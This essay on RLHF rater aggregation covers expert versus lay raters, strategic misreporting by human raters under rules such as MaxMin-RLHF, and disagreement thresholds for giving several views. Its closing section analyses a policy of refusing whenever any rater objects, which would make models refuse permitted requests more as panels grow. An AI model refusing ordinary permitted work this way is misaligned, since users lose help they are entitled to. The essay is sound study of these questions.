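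Many studies avoid the question of whether experts or lay raters are right by defining the expert labels as correct. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) found that the political leanings and sexist attitudes of 109 crowdworkers affected how accurately they tagged misogynistic tweets, with accuracy defined as agreement with experts. If the experts lean one way politically, workers who lean the same way may look more accurate than they are.

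Fleisig and colleagues cite other work, including a 2019 study by Patton and others, as evidence that labels vary with raters' demographics, politics and community membership. In a 2023 study, Fleisig and others found that race was important for predicting disagreement about hate speech, but gender and education were not. A developer who wants to know how a joke about Black people affects its targets therefore has good reason to recruit Black raters, but less reason to balance the panel by education.

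### What each group can offer

Experts have the stronger claim to judge when a question has a right answer that most people don't know. If a chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, the response is dangerous however many lay raters like it. Experts may also apply a standard more consistently, but this needs checking in each field. Agreement among experts grading ovarian cancer slides, for example, is low.

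Ethicists are divided on basic principles. About 60% of the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect. Five philosophers chosen at random from a group split this way would all agree only about 9% of the time. A developer who hires a single ethicist will not see this disagreement and can mistake one school's answer for the expert answer.

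Lay raters are cheaper, so a developer can hire more of them. Suppose a doctor is right about a factual question 90% of the time, while lay raters are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. A majority vote of nine lay raters is as reliable as the doctor, by Condorcet's formula. But the formula doesn't apply if the lay raters all lack the same piece of information.

Developers can sometimes supply the context that lay raters lack. Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence that telling raters about an author's probable race or dialect changes how they judge hate speech. They also report that more than half of the crowdworkers in one survey wanted more context. Better instructions for lay raters may therefore remove part of an expert's advantage.

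Lay raters can also represent the public, which a handful of specialists can't, but only if they are sampled deliberately. Even a representative panel of five will rarely include a deaf person. Fleisig and colleagues add that combined labels tend to agree more with white raters than with others. Coyne argues that when raters' judgments serve as evidence of harm, including a wide range of people matters more than matching each group's share of the population, because outsiders often can't anticipate how a decision will hurt someone.

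### Experts on facts and the public on values

A natural compromise is to let experts settle the facts and the public settle the values. Coyne proposes something similar, treating medication doses as a factual matter and leaving political controversies to representative panels. The compromise works well when the factual question is narrow. For example, doctors can estimate how often implant surgery causes an infection, and it would make no sense to put that figure to a public vote.

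But the compromise fails when the developer asks whether the chatbot's advice to operate soon protects the child from harm. Suppose doctors answer by comparing scores on a speech test at age five. A child without an implant who is fluent in sign language may do very badly on this test, so waiting looks harmful. If the doctors instead test how well children communicate in any language, waiting may look much less harmful for a child whose parents sign. The choice of test therefore largely determines whether a signing childhood counts as a good outcome, even though it seems like a technical decision for doctors.

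Lay raters' judgments, too, can mix values with factual mistakes. Panel members who think that a deaf life is worse may be expressing a value, but they may also have false beliefs about how deaf people live. If they changed their minds after talking to deaf adults, it would be hard to tell how much of the change came from correcting those beliefs and how much from a change in values.

The developer can reduce the problem by asking narrower questions before it asks anyone for a single "harmful" label. Doctors could report the risks of surgery and how waiting would likely affect both speech and signing. Several deaf raters, including some with implants, could say which outcomes the doctors had left out and whether the wording is demeaning. An ethicist could explain where the arguments conflict, and a representative panel could read all this before voting on whether the chatbot should recommend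 surgery.

Under this arrangement, the doctors' answer should decide the question of surgical risk, and a clear consensus among the deaf raters should normally decide the question of wording. The ethicist's verdict should count only as far as her reasons support it. The panel's vote is the best available basis for the recommendation itself, but it still depends on which outcomes the doctors measured and which deaf adults the panel heard from.

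## Incentives to misreport when minority views are protected

All the rules described so far assume that raters answer sincerely. But a rater who cares what the model does can sometimes get a better result by giving a false answer. Rules that protect minorities give raters another reason to misreport, because they favour whoever appears to lose the most.

### Lying about the runner-up

Our five raters compared a full answer (A), a polite refusal (B) and a refusal with a lecture (C). Three ranked them A, B, C, and two ranked them B, C, A. Under the Borda count, which standard reward learning approximates, B came first. If two of the three who prefer A had pretended that B was their last choice, A would have come first.

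| Reports | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of B | Average win rate of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | B |
| Two raters falsely put B last | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |

The two raters can report their view of A truthfully and misreport only when they see the two refusals side by side, by always choosing the lecture. This looks the same as a sincere preference for lectures. The raters who want B can't retaliate, because they already rank B first and A last.

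The same lie can backfire if the liars misjudge how the other raters will rank the responses. If the other two raters had ranked them C, B, A, honest reports would have made A the winner. But if all three supporters of A had put B last as a precaution, C's average win rate would have risen to 0.7, and C, the lecture they actually liked least, would have won.

Changing the voting rule does not remove the incentive to misreport. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule picks a single winner from people's rankings and at least three options can win, then either one person always gets their way or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting. A rule is called strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting.

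The theorem shows that a rater can gain by misreporting in some situation, but not that such situations are common or that raters would recognise them. It makes an exception for choices between two options, because in a majority vote between two options nobody gains by voting against their favourite. Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, but this may not remove the incentive to misreport. A reward model generalises from each comparison to other prompts, so a rater could misreport on one prompt to influence the responses to another.

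### Exaggerating to look worst off

Even with two options, people can gain by lying if the rule considers how much they care. MaxMin-RLHF is such a rule, since it favours the group with the lowest reward. Suppose 80% of raters get a benefit of 1 from response A and 0.6 from response B, while the other 20% get 0.7 from A and 0.8 from B. If the rule has to pick one response, it picks A, because the worse-off group gets 0.7 under A and 0.6 under B.

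If the minority falsely reports that A is worth 0.3 to it, the rule picks B. Each member of the minority gains 0.1, each member of the majority loses 0.4, and the average benefit falls from 0.94 to 0.64. The majority is now the worse-off group, so the false report has made the rule harm the group it is meant to protect.

Raters can tell this lie through ordinary comparisons, without stating any numbers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people who get 0.1 more utility from B than from A choose B about 52% of the time. To make the gap look like 0.5, they only need to choose B about 62% of the time.

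Letting the model mix the two responses reduces the minority's gain from lying but doesn't remove it. With honest reports, the max-min rule would choose A 40% of the time, for an expected benefit of 0.76 to each group. The minority's lie reduces A's share to 22% and raises the minority's expected benefit to 0.78.

The majority can misreport too. If it reports that B is worth only 0.2, the rule selects A again. The minority can then lower its figure for A to 0.1, and so on, until each group reports that its less preferred response is worthless. The developer then has a tie and no information about who would really be harmed.

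The majority does the most damage by exaggerating when the minority needs the protection. If A were really worth only 0.1 to the minority, honest reports would lead to B. By reporting that B is worth nothing to them, the majority could get A instead, gaining 0.4 per person while each member of the minority loses 0.7.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) state in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a rule is strategyproof only if each person gets their favourite outcome from a menu that depends solely on other people's reports. Max-min breaks this condition because the minority could get either A or B depending on what it reports, and it prefers B, but an honest report gets it A. To protect the worst off, a rule has to grant people's wishes when their losses are large and sometimes refuse when their losses are small, which gives people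 with small losses a reason to exaggerate them.

### What one dishonest rater can do

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof. In their example, one of two raters pretends to dislike a feature they don't care about, which raises that rater's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other's from 0.5 to 0.375.

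They also prove that a single dishonest rater can ruin the outcome under a different method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, which aims to maximise the average benefit. In a simplified version of their example, ten of 11 raters each get a benefit of 0.1 from response A and nothing from response B. The eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. B also rhymes, which none of the raters value, but the eleventh falsely claims to value rhyme so much that B is worth slightly more than 1 to them. B's reported total is then higher than A's, so the method chooses B, and the real total benefit falls from 1 to 0.01.

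This works only because the liar can claim a much stronger preference than the honest raters have. If the developer scaled everyone's reports to the same overall strength, one rater could not outweigh ten. But scaling would also hide real differences in stakes, such as those between low-income students and everyone else in the Pell Grant example.

Making a method fully strategyproof can do just as much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable average benefit, or 1% with 100 raters. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method that always gives one response and can choose among three or more must follow a single rater. With five raters, for example, that rater's favourite response might be worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, while a second response is worth 0.99 to them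 and 1 to each of the others. Following the single rater then gives an average benefit of 0.2, when the second response would give nearly 1.

Picking the rater at random does not improve the guarantee. If five raters each have a different favourite that is worthless to the others, but all share a second choice worth 0.99, following a randomly picked rater still gives an average of 0.2.

### Taking the median on each feature

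These limits apply when raters can have any preferences at all. Kleine Buening and colleagues do better by assuming that preferences have more structure. Their method works as follows:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each rater's comparisons, with a weight for each item on a fixed list of features, such as detail or courtesy.
2. Calculate a margin of error for each rater's weights.
3. Take the median weight across raters for each feature.
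4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

Suppose five raters' weights on detail are −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The mean is 0.6 and the median is 1. If the first rater reports −100 instead of −2, the mean drops to −19, but the median stays at 1. A rater can shift the median only by reporting a weight on the other side of it, which moves the result away from what they want.

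The method assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the policy can adjust every feature independently. The second assumption is doubtful for text, since a more detailed response is usually longer. A rater who likes detail but dislikes long responses might therefore gain by misreporting one of these preferences.

The method also needs many varied comparisons from each rater. Because the estimated weights contain errors, a rater may still gain slightly by lying, and halving the bound on that gain takes about four times as many comparisons. One part of the bound on lost benefit also grows with the number of raters, so keeping that part constant when the number of raters doubles takes four times as many comparisons from each.

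The method protects minorities with strong preferences poorly because the median doesn't depend on how far other people's weights are from it. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant has a mean benefit of 3.2 units but a median benefit of −1, so the method would leave it out. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that the result approaches the best average benefit as raters and data increase, but this holds only if the median approaches the mean. Adding raters never makes that happen when preferences are this lopsided.

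### Charging raters for their influence

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a rater gains by exaggerating. One rater gives the first of two answers a probability of 0.6, and everyone else gives it 0.2. The rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gave each answer, then rescales the two figures to add up to 1. If everyone reports honestly, the first answer gets 1/3. If the lone rater reports 13/15 (about 0.87) instead, it gets exactly 0.6, the probability they actually hold, however many people disagree. To discourage such misreporting, the paper proposes making raters pay for the harm that their reports do to others.

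The remedy comes from auction theory. Suppose three raters each gain 1 unit if the model answers the video-game prompt, and two dissenters each gain 2 units if it refuses. A rule that maximises the total gain chooses refusal, 4 to 3. If either dissenter were removed, answering would win 3 to 2, so each dissenter pays the 1-unit difference.

If one of the three claims to gain 3 units instead of 1, the answer wins 5 to 4. But the other four raters now get 2 units in total, instead of the 4 a refusal would have given them. The liar pays the 2-unit difference for an answer worth only 1 unit to them.

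The charges deter people from lying alone but not from lying together. If all three claim to gain 10 units, the answer would still win if any one person's claim were removed, so none of them pays.

Minorities can win under this scheme if they care enough, but they may have to pay. In the example above, when everyone reports honestly, the two dissenters pay and the other three do not. The scheme also assumes that money is worth the same to everyone, so the charges weigh more heavily on poorer raters. Park and colleagues acknowledge that most existing RLHF does not impose such costs, and suggest that governments could use taxes or companies could adjust raters' pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

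### Reweighting raters over time

Another option is to make dishonest raters lose influence instead of money. In Hao and Duan's *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), raters repeatedly estimate the probability that one response is better than another. The developer then learns which response customers preferred and updates each rater's weight $w$:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}}\,(1 - \alpha \times \text{average squared error})$$

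The number $\alpha$ controls how quickly weights fall. A rater who thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer a response has an expected squared error of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%, so exaggerating reduces their influence in later rounds.

Scoring raters against customers' preferences treats those preferences as the truth. With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets $\alpha$ at about 0.12. If customers always prefer full answers, a rater who keeps giving those answers a probability of 0.2 will end up with about 1/1,800 of the weight of one who gives them 0.8, so a sincere minority would have almost no influence.

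Weighting raters by their agreement with customers could also lead dissenters to conform. Hao and Duan's proof that raters do best by reporting honestly assumes that they expect customers to share their preferences. A dissenter who knows that customers disagree would keep more weight by predicting the customers' choice than by reporting their own preference. The proof also assumes that raters want as much weight as possible over the whole process, so it gives little protection against someone who cares about a single decision.

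Hao and Duan find that the median is not strategyproof in their setting. Their result differs from that of Kleine Buening and colleagues because the two papers assume raters have different motives. Hao and Duan's raters want the system to select their own report, so they try to guess where the median will be, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues' raters care only about the final policy.

### Limiting what a false report can achieve

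Population-proportional alignment limits how much a group can gain by lying, but it does not make honesty the best strategy. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with a share $w$ of the population cannot push the probability of its favourite response above $(w+1)/2$. This limit is loose for small groups, at 60% for a group with 20% of the population and 50.5% for a group with 1%.

Misreporting often gains raters less than this limit allows. In the earlier example, nine of the 23 raters preferred a refusal, and the proportional policy refused 38% of the time. The general limit would allow those nine to raise the refusal rate to 70% by misreporting, and a tighter version would allow 44%, but no false ranking by the nine raises it above 38%.

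Kim and colleagues also simulated groups that misreported their rankings of films. On average, misreporting raised the probability of the group's favourite film by 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF and 1.2 points under Nash learning. The gain was less than 0.1 points under a version of the proportional method that leans slightly towards majority winners.

#### Random dictatorship and separate votes

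Under random dictatorship, the developer picks a rater at random and follows that rater's choice. A rater's report matters only if the developer picks that rater, so nobody gains by misreporting their favourite. In the 80–20 example, the model would give A 80% of the time and B 20%, for an average benefit of 0.88. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, if preferences are weighted sums of known features, a single model that varies its responses can give everyone the same expected benefit as this lottery, or come arbitrarily close.

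They also show that issue-by-issue voting is strategyproof under the same assumption. Each choice between two options gets its own vote, and only the direction of a rater's preference counts, so exaggerating has no effect. A false vote on one issue also can't get the rater a better result on another.

Standard RLHF on pooled labels can be strategyproof under narrow conditions. Raters must always choose the response they prefer, the model must be given the same pairs of responses as in training, and it must choose between them at random with the probabilities that the reward model predicts. The expected benefits are then the same as if a randomly chosen rater picked the response each time. In the first example above, raters could gain by lying because the model always gave the response with the highest score. The final step of training therefore affects whether raters have a reason to lie.

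Random dictatorship does worst when a small group cares a lot and the majority mildly disagrees. In the Pell Grant example, the model would mention the grant only 20% of the time, for an average gain of 0.64 units instead of 3.2. Under issue-by-issue majority voting, the model would never mention it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found less severe losses on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, where such extreme conflicts did not arise. But among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses, random dictatorship still left some worse off than a model that chose between the options at random. A developer can require a minimum benefit for every person (Wojtowicz and colleagues treat max-min as a special case of this), but the minimum depends on what people report about their own losses, so it brings back the incentive to exaggerate.

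| Remedy | What discourages lying | What a minority gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Median on each feature | Extreme reports don't move the median | Extra influence when it has more at stake |
| Payments | Raters pay for the losses they cause others | Money, when its reports change the result |
| Reweighting over time | Wrong predictions reduce future influence | Nearly all influence, if customers keep disagreeing |
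| Population-proportional alignment | A limit on each group's gain | Protection from serious harm when the model gives other groups' favourites |
| Random dictatorship | A report counts only if the developer picks that rater | Protection whenever the developer picks someone else |
| Issue-by-issue majority voting | Only the direction of a preference counts | Every issue on which it is outvoted |

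None of these remedies guarantees the worst-off group the best outcome available to it, as max-min would if everyone were honest.

### How likely raters are to manipulate a model

To manipulate a model, a rater has to care about the outcome, know roughly how the developer combines labels, and guess how other people will answer. Paid raters seldom meet all three conditions. They may never use the model, and their labels are a small part of a large dataset.

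Indirect evidence, from an imitation lending app rather than a preference dataset, suggests that raters who don't know the rule would struggle to exploit it. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) describes a field experiment in Kenya in which participants earned a reward if the app guessed that they had a high income. Those who could see the app's formula tended to change their behaviour in the rewarded direction, though their responses varied a lot. Those with only limited information about the formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction.

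Beliefs about a model can also change labels without dishonesty. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about an AI agent's abilities shifted their preferences between its possible actions. A person might approve of a risky route only if they expect the agent to follow it competently. Some raters therefore consider what an agent will do after training, but that is very different from lying to control it.

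Paid raters probably have a stronger incentive to hide their dissent. If a company drops raters who disagree with its researchers or with each other, a dissenter who needs the work has a reason to report what the others probably think. The labels would then show more agreement than exists, and no voting rule could recover the missing views.

Open feedback buttons and public votes are more exposed to misreporting because they attract people who care about the result, and those people can coordinate or use several accounts. A limit based on a group's share of the population helps little if the group can appear larger than it is.

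Publishing the rule makes it easier to criticise and to game. For example, the published formula for scoring OpenAI's participant-written criteria gives a person more influence when they are the only one to rate a criterion than when several people rate it. Sixteen allies could therefore multiply their influence by writing 16 slightly different versions of one criterion, unless the developer merged them.

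These papers use constructed examples and simulations, and do not document any case of raters misreporting to steer a language model. Hao and Duan's real-world parallels are users who give extreme scores to shift an average rating and weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain. The papers therefore provide no evidence of how often such misreporting happens in AI training.

The risk of manipulation in a closed pool of paid raters seems too small to justify giving up minority protection. For a public vote, the developer should first search for false reports that would change the result. An and Du warn that weak searches in research on learned auctions have made rules look safe when a stronger search could find profitable lies.

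A developer can also rely less on what people report about their own losses. To decide whether a chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, the developer can look up how much money eligible students would receive, an amount nobody can change by exaggerating.

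## Using disagreement to decide when a model should give several views

The rules so far use raters' labels to choose which answer a model gives. A developer can also use disagreement between raters to choose what kind of answer the model gives. It would answer directly when most people would agree, and respond in some other way when they would not.

### Setting a threshold

The procedure has three steps:

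1. Predict how people would divide over the possible answers, using a model trained on individual raters' labels.
2. Check separately how sure the model is about the facts.
3. If the predicted disagreement is above a threshold, switch to another kind of response.

The best response depends on why people disagree. If they read an ambiguous prompt in different ways, the model can ask what the user meant. If they have different values, it can set out several views. If the evidence is limited, it can give a hedged answer, and if somebody has to make a decision, it can refer the matter to a human.

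*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* offers a simple measure of disagreement. If a share $a$ of raters give one of two possible answers, then

$$d = 1 - 2\,|a - 0.5|$$

This is 0 when raters are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. The three-to-two split over the video-game prompt scores 0.8.

The second step is necessary because a model's uncertainty doesn't predict disagreement among people well. In the same paper, a toxicity classifier's uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.28 with raters' disagreement, compared with about 0.46 for an output trained to predict disagreement.

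Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 0.4. The splits in this table are invented:

| Question | Split | Disagreement | Does the model know the facts? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain? | 95–5 | 0.1 | Yes | Answer directly |
| Is the mushroom in this photo safe to eat? | 90–10 | 0.2 | No | Hedge and advise against eating it |
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | 70–30 | 0.6 | Yes, but they don't settle the question | Set out several views |
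| Do childhood vaccines cause autism? | 75–25 | 0.5 | Yes | Say no |

The threshold works for the question about meat but fails for the one about vaccines. Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, so an answer that presented two sides would mislead the user. Raising the threshold to 0.55 would fix this example. But if another 5% of people came to believe the false claim, both questions would score 0.6, and no threshold could separate them. A higher threshold also misses more objections from small minorities. If a joke demeans 10% of people and only they object to it, the disagreement is 0.2.

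The check on facts therefore has to take priority over the disagreement threshold. When the evidence settles a question, the model should give that answer however many people disagree, and it can explain why the false belief is common. Someone still has to judge which questions the evidence has settled, and a model can be wrong about this even when it is confident.

### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

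*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* distinguishes three ways a model can reflect a range of opinion. One is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. The table applies all three to the question of whether a government should tighten gun laws, assuming 61% of people want stricter ones.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Example | Main difficulty |
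|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the whole range of reasonable answers | Sets out the main positions on gun laws | Someone must decide which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Faithfully adopts a perspective on request | Argues for gun rights when a user asks for that view | Someone must decide which perspectives to allow, and broad ones can become stereotypes |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | Supports stricter laws in 61% of conversations | Someone must choose the population, and the model repeats its harmful opinions too |

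A disagreement threshold fits Overton pluralism best. Steerable pluralism responds to a user's request, and distributional pluralism is mainly useful for simulating a population, such as when testing a survey. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that developers should state whether the judgments of a whole population, a country or a subgroup define success. For example, a response that covers the range of American views on guns may leave out most of the range of views in Japan.

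The *Roadmap*'s definition of a reasonable answer has the same weakness as the threshold. An answer qualifies if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. If a quarter of people believe that vaccines cause autism, the claim could qualify through popularity alone. The *Roadmap* allows developers to add restrictions, such as for safety, and warns that a badly defined window can create false balance. A simple fix would be to count popularity only on questions that evidence can't settle.

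### How much of the range models cover

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced a test called OvertonBench. They recruited 1,208 people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person considered three of 60 questions on subjects such as healthcare, religion and family. Participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' responses represented it, and voted on statements by other participants.

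Software then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4, which means "mostly represented". The score is the share of viewpoints it covers. The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control, so a response that covered only the two held by 61% and 5% of participants would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, so the same response would score 0.66.

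The eight models averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score, ranging from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3-27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. On the weighted score, the models averaged 0.48. A response that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52, which only DeepSeek V3 exceeded, so the models often failed to satisfy even the largest group. DeepSeek V3 did best on the 45 broader questions about values but worst on the 15 political ones, where OpenAI's o4-mini came first.

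These scores probably exaggerate how much the models leave out. Only about 60 people answered each question, and the political questions produced an average of 9.6 viewpoints, so a typical group had about six members. Participants also had to feel mostly represented. A response that gives six positions equal space might mention everyone's view without making anyone feel that way, so a score of 1 may be impossible. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

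To test newer models without collecting more human ratings, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the political questions. They report a correlation of 0.88 between the resulting ranking of models and the human one, but they replaced only one model's human ratings at a time and kept those of the other seven. If we rank all eight models by their predicted scores, the correlation drops to about 0.26, largely because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first in Gemini's predictions and seventh in people's ratings. The automated scores are therefore weak evidence about which new model covers the most views.

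Models can also cover a narrower range of views when users reveal their own beliefs. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found this by breaking people's answers to a question into separate claims and checking how many of them a model's answer included. This narrowing is worrying because people who state a firm opinion may have heard the fewest alternatives.

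Ordinary alignment training may already push models towards Overton pluralism. Earlier work found that models give less varied answers after such training. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes most of this loss to the removal of poor answers and to longer responses that each combine what the model would have given in several responses before alignment training.

### Sending disputed items to human reviewers

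*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* describes a content moderation system that uses rater disagreement as a trigger. A small language model predicts both whether most raters would call a comment toxic and how much they would disagree. It was trained on about 316,000 online comments, each rated by at least ten people.

The system uses a method called conformal prediction to add a margin of error to both predictions. It measures the model's errors on comments kept out of training, then widens each new prediction enough to include the right answer about 90% of the time. A comment goes to a moderator if the widened toxicity prediction includes both "toxic" and "not toxic", or if the top of the disagreement range exceeds a threshold that moderators choose.

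Learning to predict disagreement made the model only slightly better at detecting toxicity, raising its score from 71.6 to at most 72.5 out of 100. The model would have misclassified about 41% of the comments it referred because it was unsure. Referrals for disagreement were less precise. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 85% of the disputed comments, most versions also flagged more than half of the undisputed ones. If a version flagged 56% of undisputed comments, a platform with 300 disputed comments in every 1,000 would correctly refer 255 of them and unnecessarily refer 392 others.

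The wide ranges help explain these unnecessary referrals. In one version, the range was about 0.63 wide on a 0-to-1 scale, so a comment with a predicted disagreement of 0.4 could have a range from about 0.08 to 0.72. The best version caught 95% of disputed comments and wrongly flagged 40–43% of the rest, but its ranges contained the true value only 79% of the time, short of the intended 90%.

Sending a comment to a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer knows something the raters didn't. According to the paper, moderators know the platform's policies, so they can apply a rule where the raters could only give opinions. If the policy doesn't cover the comment, referral replaces the ten raters' disagreement with one person's opinion. Human review is also too slow for most chatbot conversations, though it could work for an appeal against a refusal.

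### Acceptable answers that a single target discards

When developers keep only the most popular response as the training target, the target doesn't distinguish unacceptable responses from those that were merely less popular. Training can therefore discard good answers that the model might otherwise have presented. Chua and colleagues call this "preference-validity compression".

In a Malaysian study, participants could accept more than one response to a prompt. Response A was the most accepted on 57 of the 107 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14. But majorities accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73, so the three had almost equal support.

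A's apparent lead may come from how the researchers broke ties. Each prompt had only three raters, so ties were common. If ties always went to the response that came first alphabetically, A would win about 56 prompts even if raters accepted responses at random at the study's overall rate. This supports the narrower point that picking one winner can make a tiny lead look large. It doesn't show that the losing responses expressed distinct cultural views.

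Annotators who must choose between two responses can produce the maximum disagreement score even when they find both acceptable. The threshold should therefore use ratings of acceptability, so that a model offers several views only when each side rejects the other's choice.

### What developers tell models to do

Developers' published instructions rely on written rules instead of measured disagreement. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* uses political debate as an example of why the company writes default rules. A model has to reconcile neutrality with helping a user explore ideas freely, and its behaviour would be less predictable if it had to work out how to do this each time.

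*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the February 2025 version's rules on viewpoints, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both are user-level defaults, so a user can override them, for instance by asking for a one-sided essay. Objectivity doesn't always mean giving two sides. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* describes an example in which the model should simply answer "yes". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when a user assumes a link between vaccines and autism.

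Anthropic's constitution likewise asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and usually to keep its own opinions to itself. This restraint applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly. Disagreement therefore helps determine when Claude should give several views, but Claude has to judge whether the disagreement is reasonable, and a poll of raters doesn't settle that.

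The company's November 2025 evaluation of political even-handedness gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides and checks whether it helps equally with both. This mainly tests symmetry rather than coverage of different views, so a model that wrote an equally good one-sided essay for each side would do well.

Public opinion has some influence on these rules through OpenAI's collective alignment project and the pilot studies that OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes. But once OpenAI has written a rule, the model applies it without checking how much people disagree about a particular question.

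The range of acceptable views also varies between developers. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (*POW*, 2025) gave 28 models from eight providers tasks that indirectly drew out their political positions, and recorded which positions each model would support, stay neutral on or refuse to endorse. Many defaulted to economically left-wing and socially liberal views. DeepSeek's models were very restrictive in what they would discuss, while Google's Gemini models allowed the widest range.

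Outsiders can read and criticise written rules, and the rules don't change when a false belief becomes popular. But the people who write them can't foresee every dispute. A developer could use predicted disagreement to find prompts that the rules handle badly, then have people revise the rules. False alarms would then take up some staff time instead of giving users misleading answers.

### False balance and unwelcome views

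Giving several views can make a weak position look as strong as its rivals. The *Roadmap* suggests stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though it noted in 2024 that models struggled to do this. A model needs to state support and certainty separately. Saying only that a quarter of people believe the vaccine claim would make it sound respectable, so the model should also say that large studies have found no evidence for it.

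For moral questions, there may be no studies to cite. Suppose 20% of people in some country think women should not be allowed to vote. A coverage score would reward a model for making those people feel represented. A student who asks why people opposed women's suffrage needs an accurate description of their views, which is different from an endorsement. But a user who asks whether women should vote should get a plain yes. A developer therefore needs a minimum moral standard as well as a disagreement score.

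TechRadar criticises OpenAI for implying that a model can add "important context" without entering the controversy. The objection is fair because choosing which facts to include can favour one side. But it applies equally to direct answers, so it is a reason to check how context is chosen for bias rather than omit it.

### Users who want a recommendation

Someone choosing between two cancer treatments may find a list of perspectives useless. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On OpenAI's Model Spec* proposes that models separate facts from values and give conditional answers instead of vaguely presenting both sides. The model could say that one treatment offers a better chance of long-term survival and the other has milder side effects, so the first is the better choice if survival matters most to the patient. If the user has stated a priority, the model can recommend one treatment. This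 is still pluralistic, because a patient with other priorities would get a different recommendation.

The *Roadmap* cites studies in which opinionated advice from language models affected users' judgments. This is another reason not to give everyone a confident opinion on a question such as whether to eat meat, since one model could influence millions of people in the same direction.

Many disagreements don't call for several views. Raters disagree about chatbot responses mostly over matters such as length and format, and users would be annoyed by a model that discussed the case for and against a bulleted list. A model should give several views when the disagreement would affect the user's decision. Developers also need to check how they evaluate such responses, because Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges unfairly penalise models for asking clarifying questions.

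It is less clear how users react to answers that cover many views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with an earlier study in which people judged the political slant of the same models. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted (correlation −0.41), but with only seven models, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance. Neither measure shows whether people trust a multi-view answer more, find it more useful or change their minds after reading it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave trust and the effects of hedging and long answers to future work.

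### When the model has to act one way

A model can describe several views about whether it should explain how to pick a lock, but it must still decide whether to explain it. This problem is common because people disagree most about prompts of medium to fairly high severity, where refusal is a serious option, as Li and colleagues found. A partial answer sometimes helps, as with the video-game prompt, but partial instructions for picking a lock may satisfy nobody.

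Zhang and colleagues mention one possible policy of refusing if any users think the model should. Under this policy, the model would become more cautious just because the developer had hired more raters. If 10% of the public would object to a prompt, a random panel of five has a 41% chance of including at least one objector, and a panel of 20 has an 88% chance.

Setting the threshold as a fixed share of objectors avoids this problem. For example, the developer could have the model refuse a request if more than 30% of people object, and lower the threshold to 5% for requests that could lead to deaths. Larger panels would then make the estimate more accurate without making the policy stricter.
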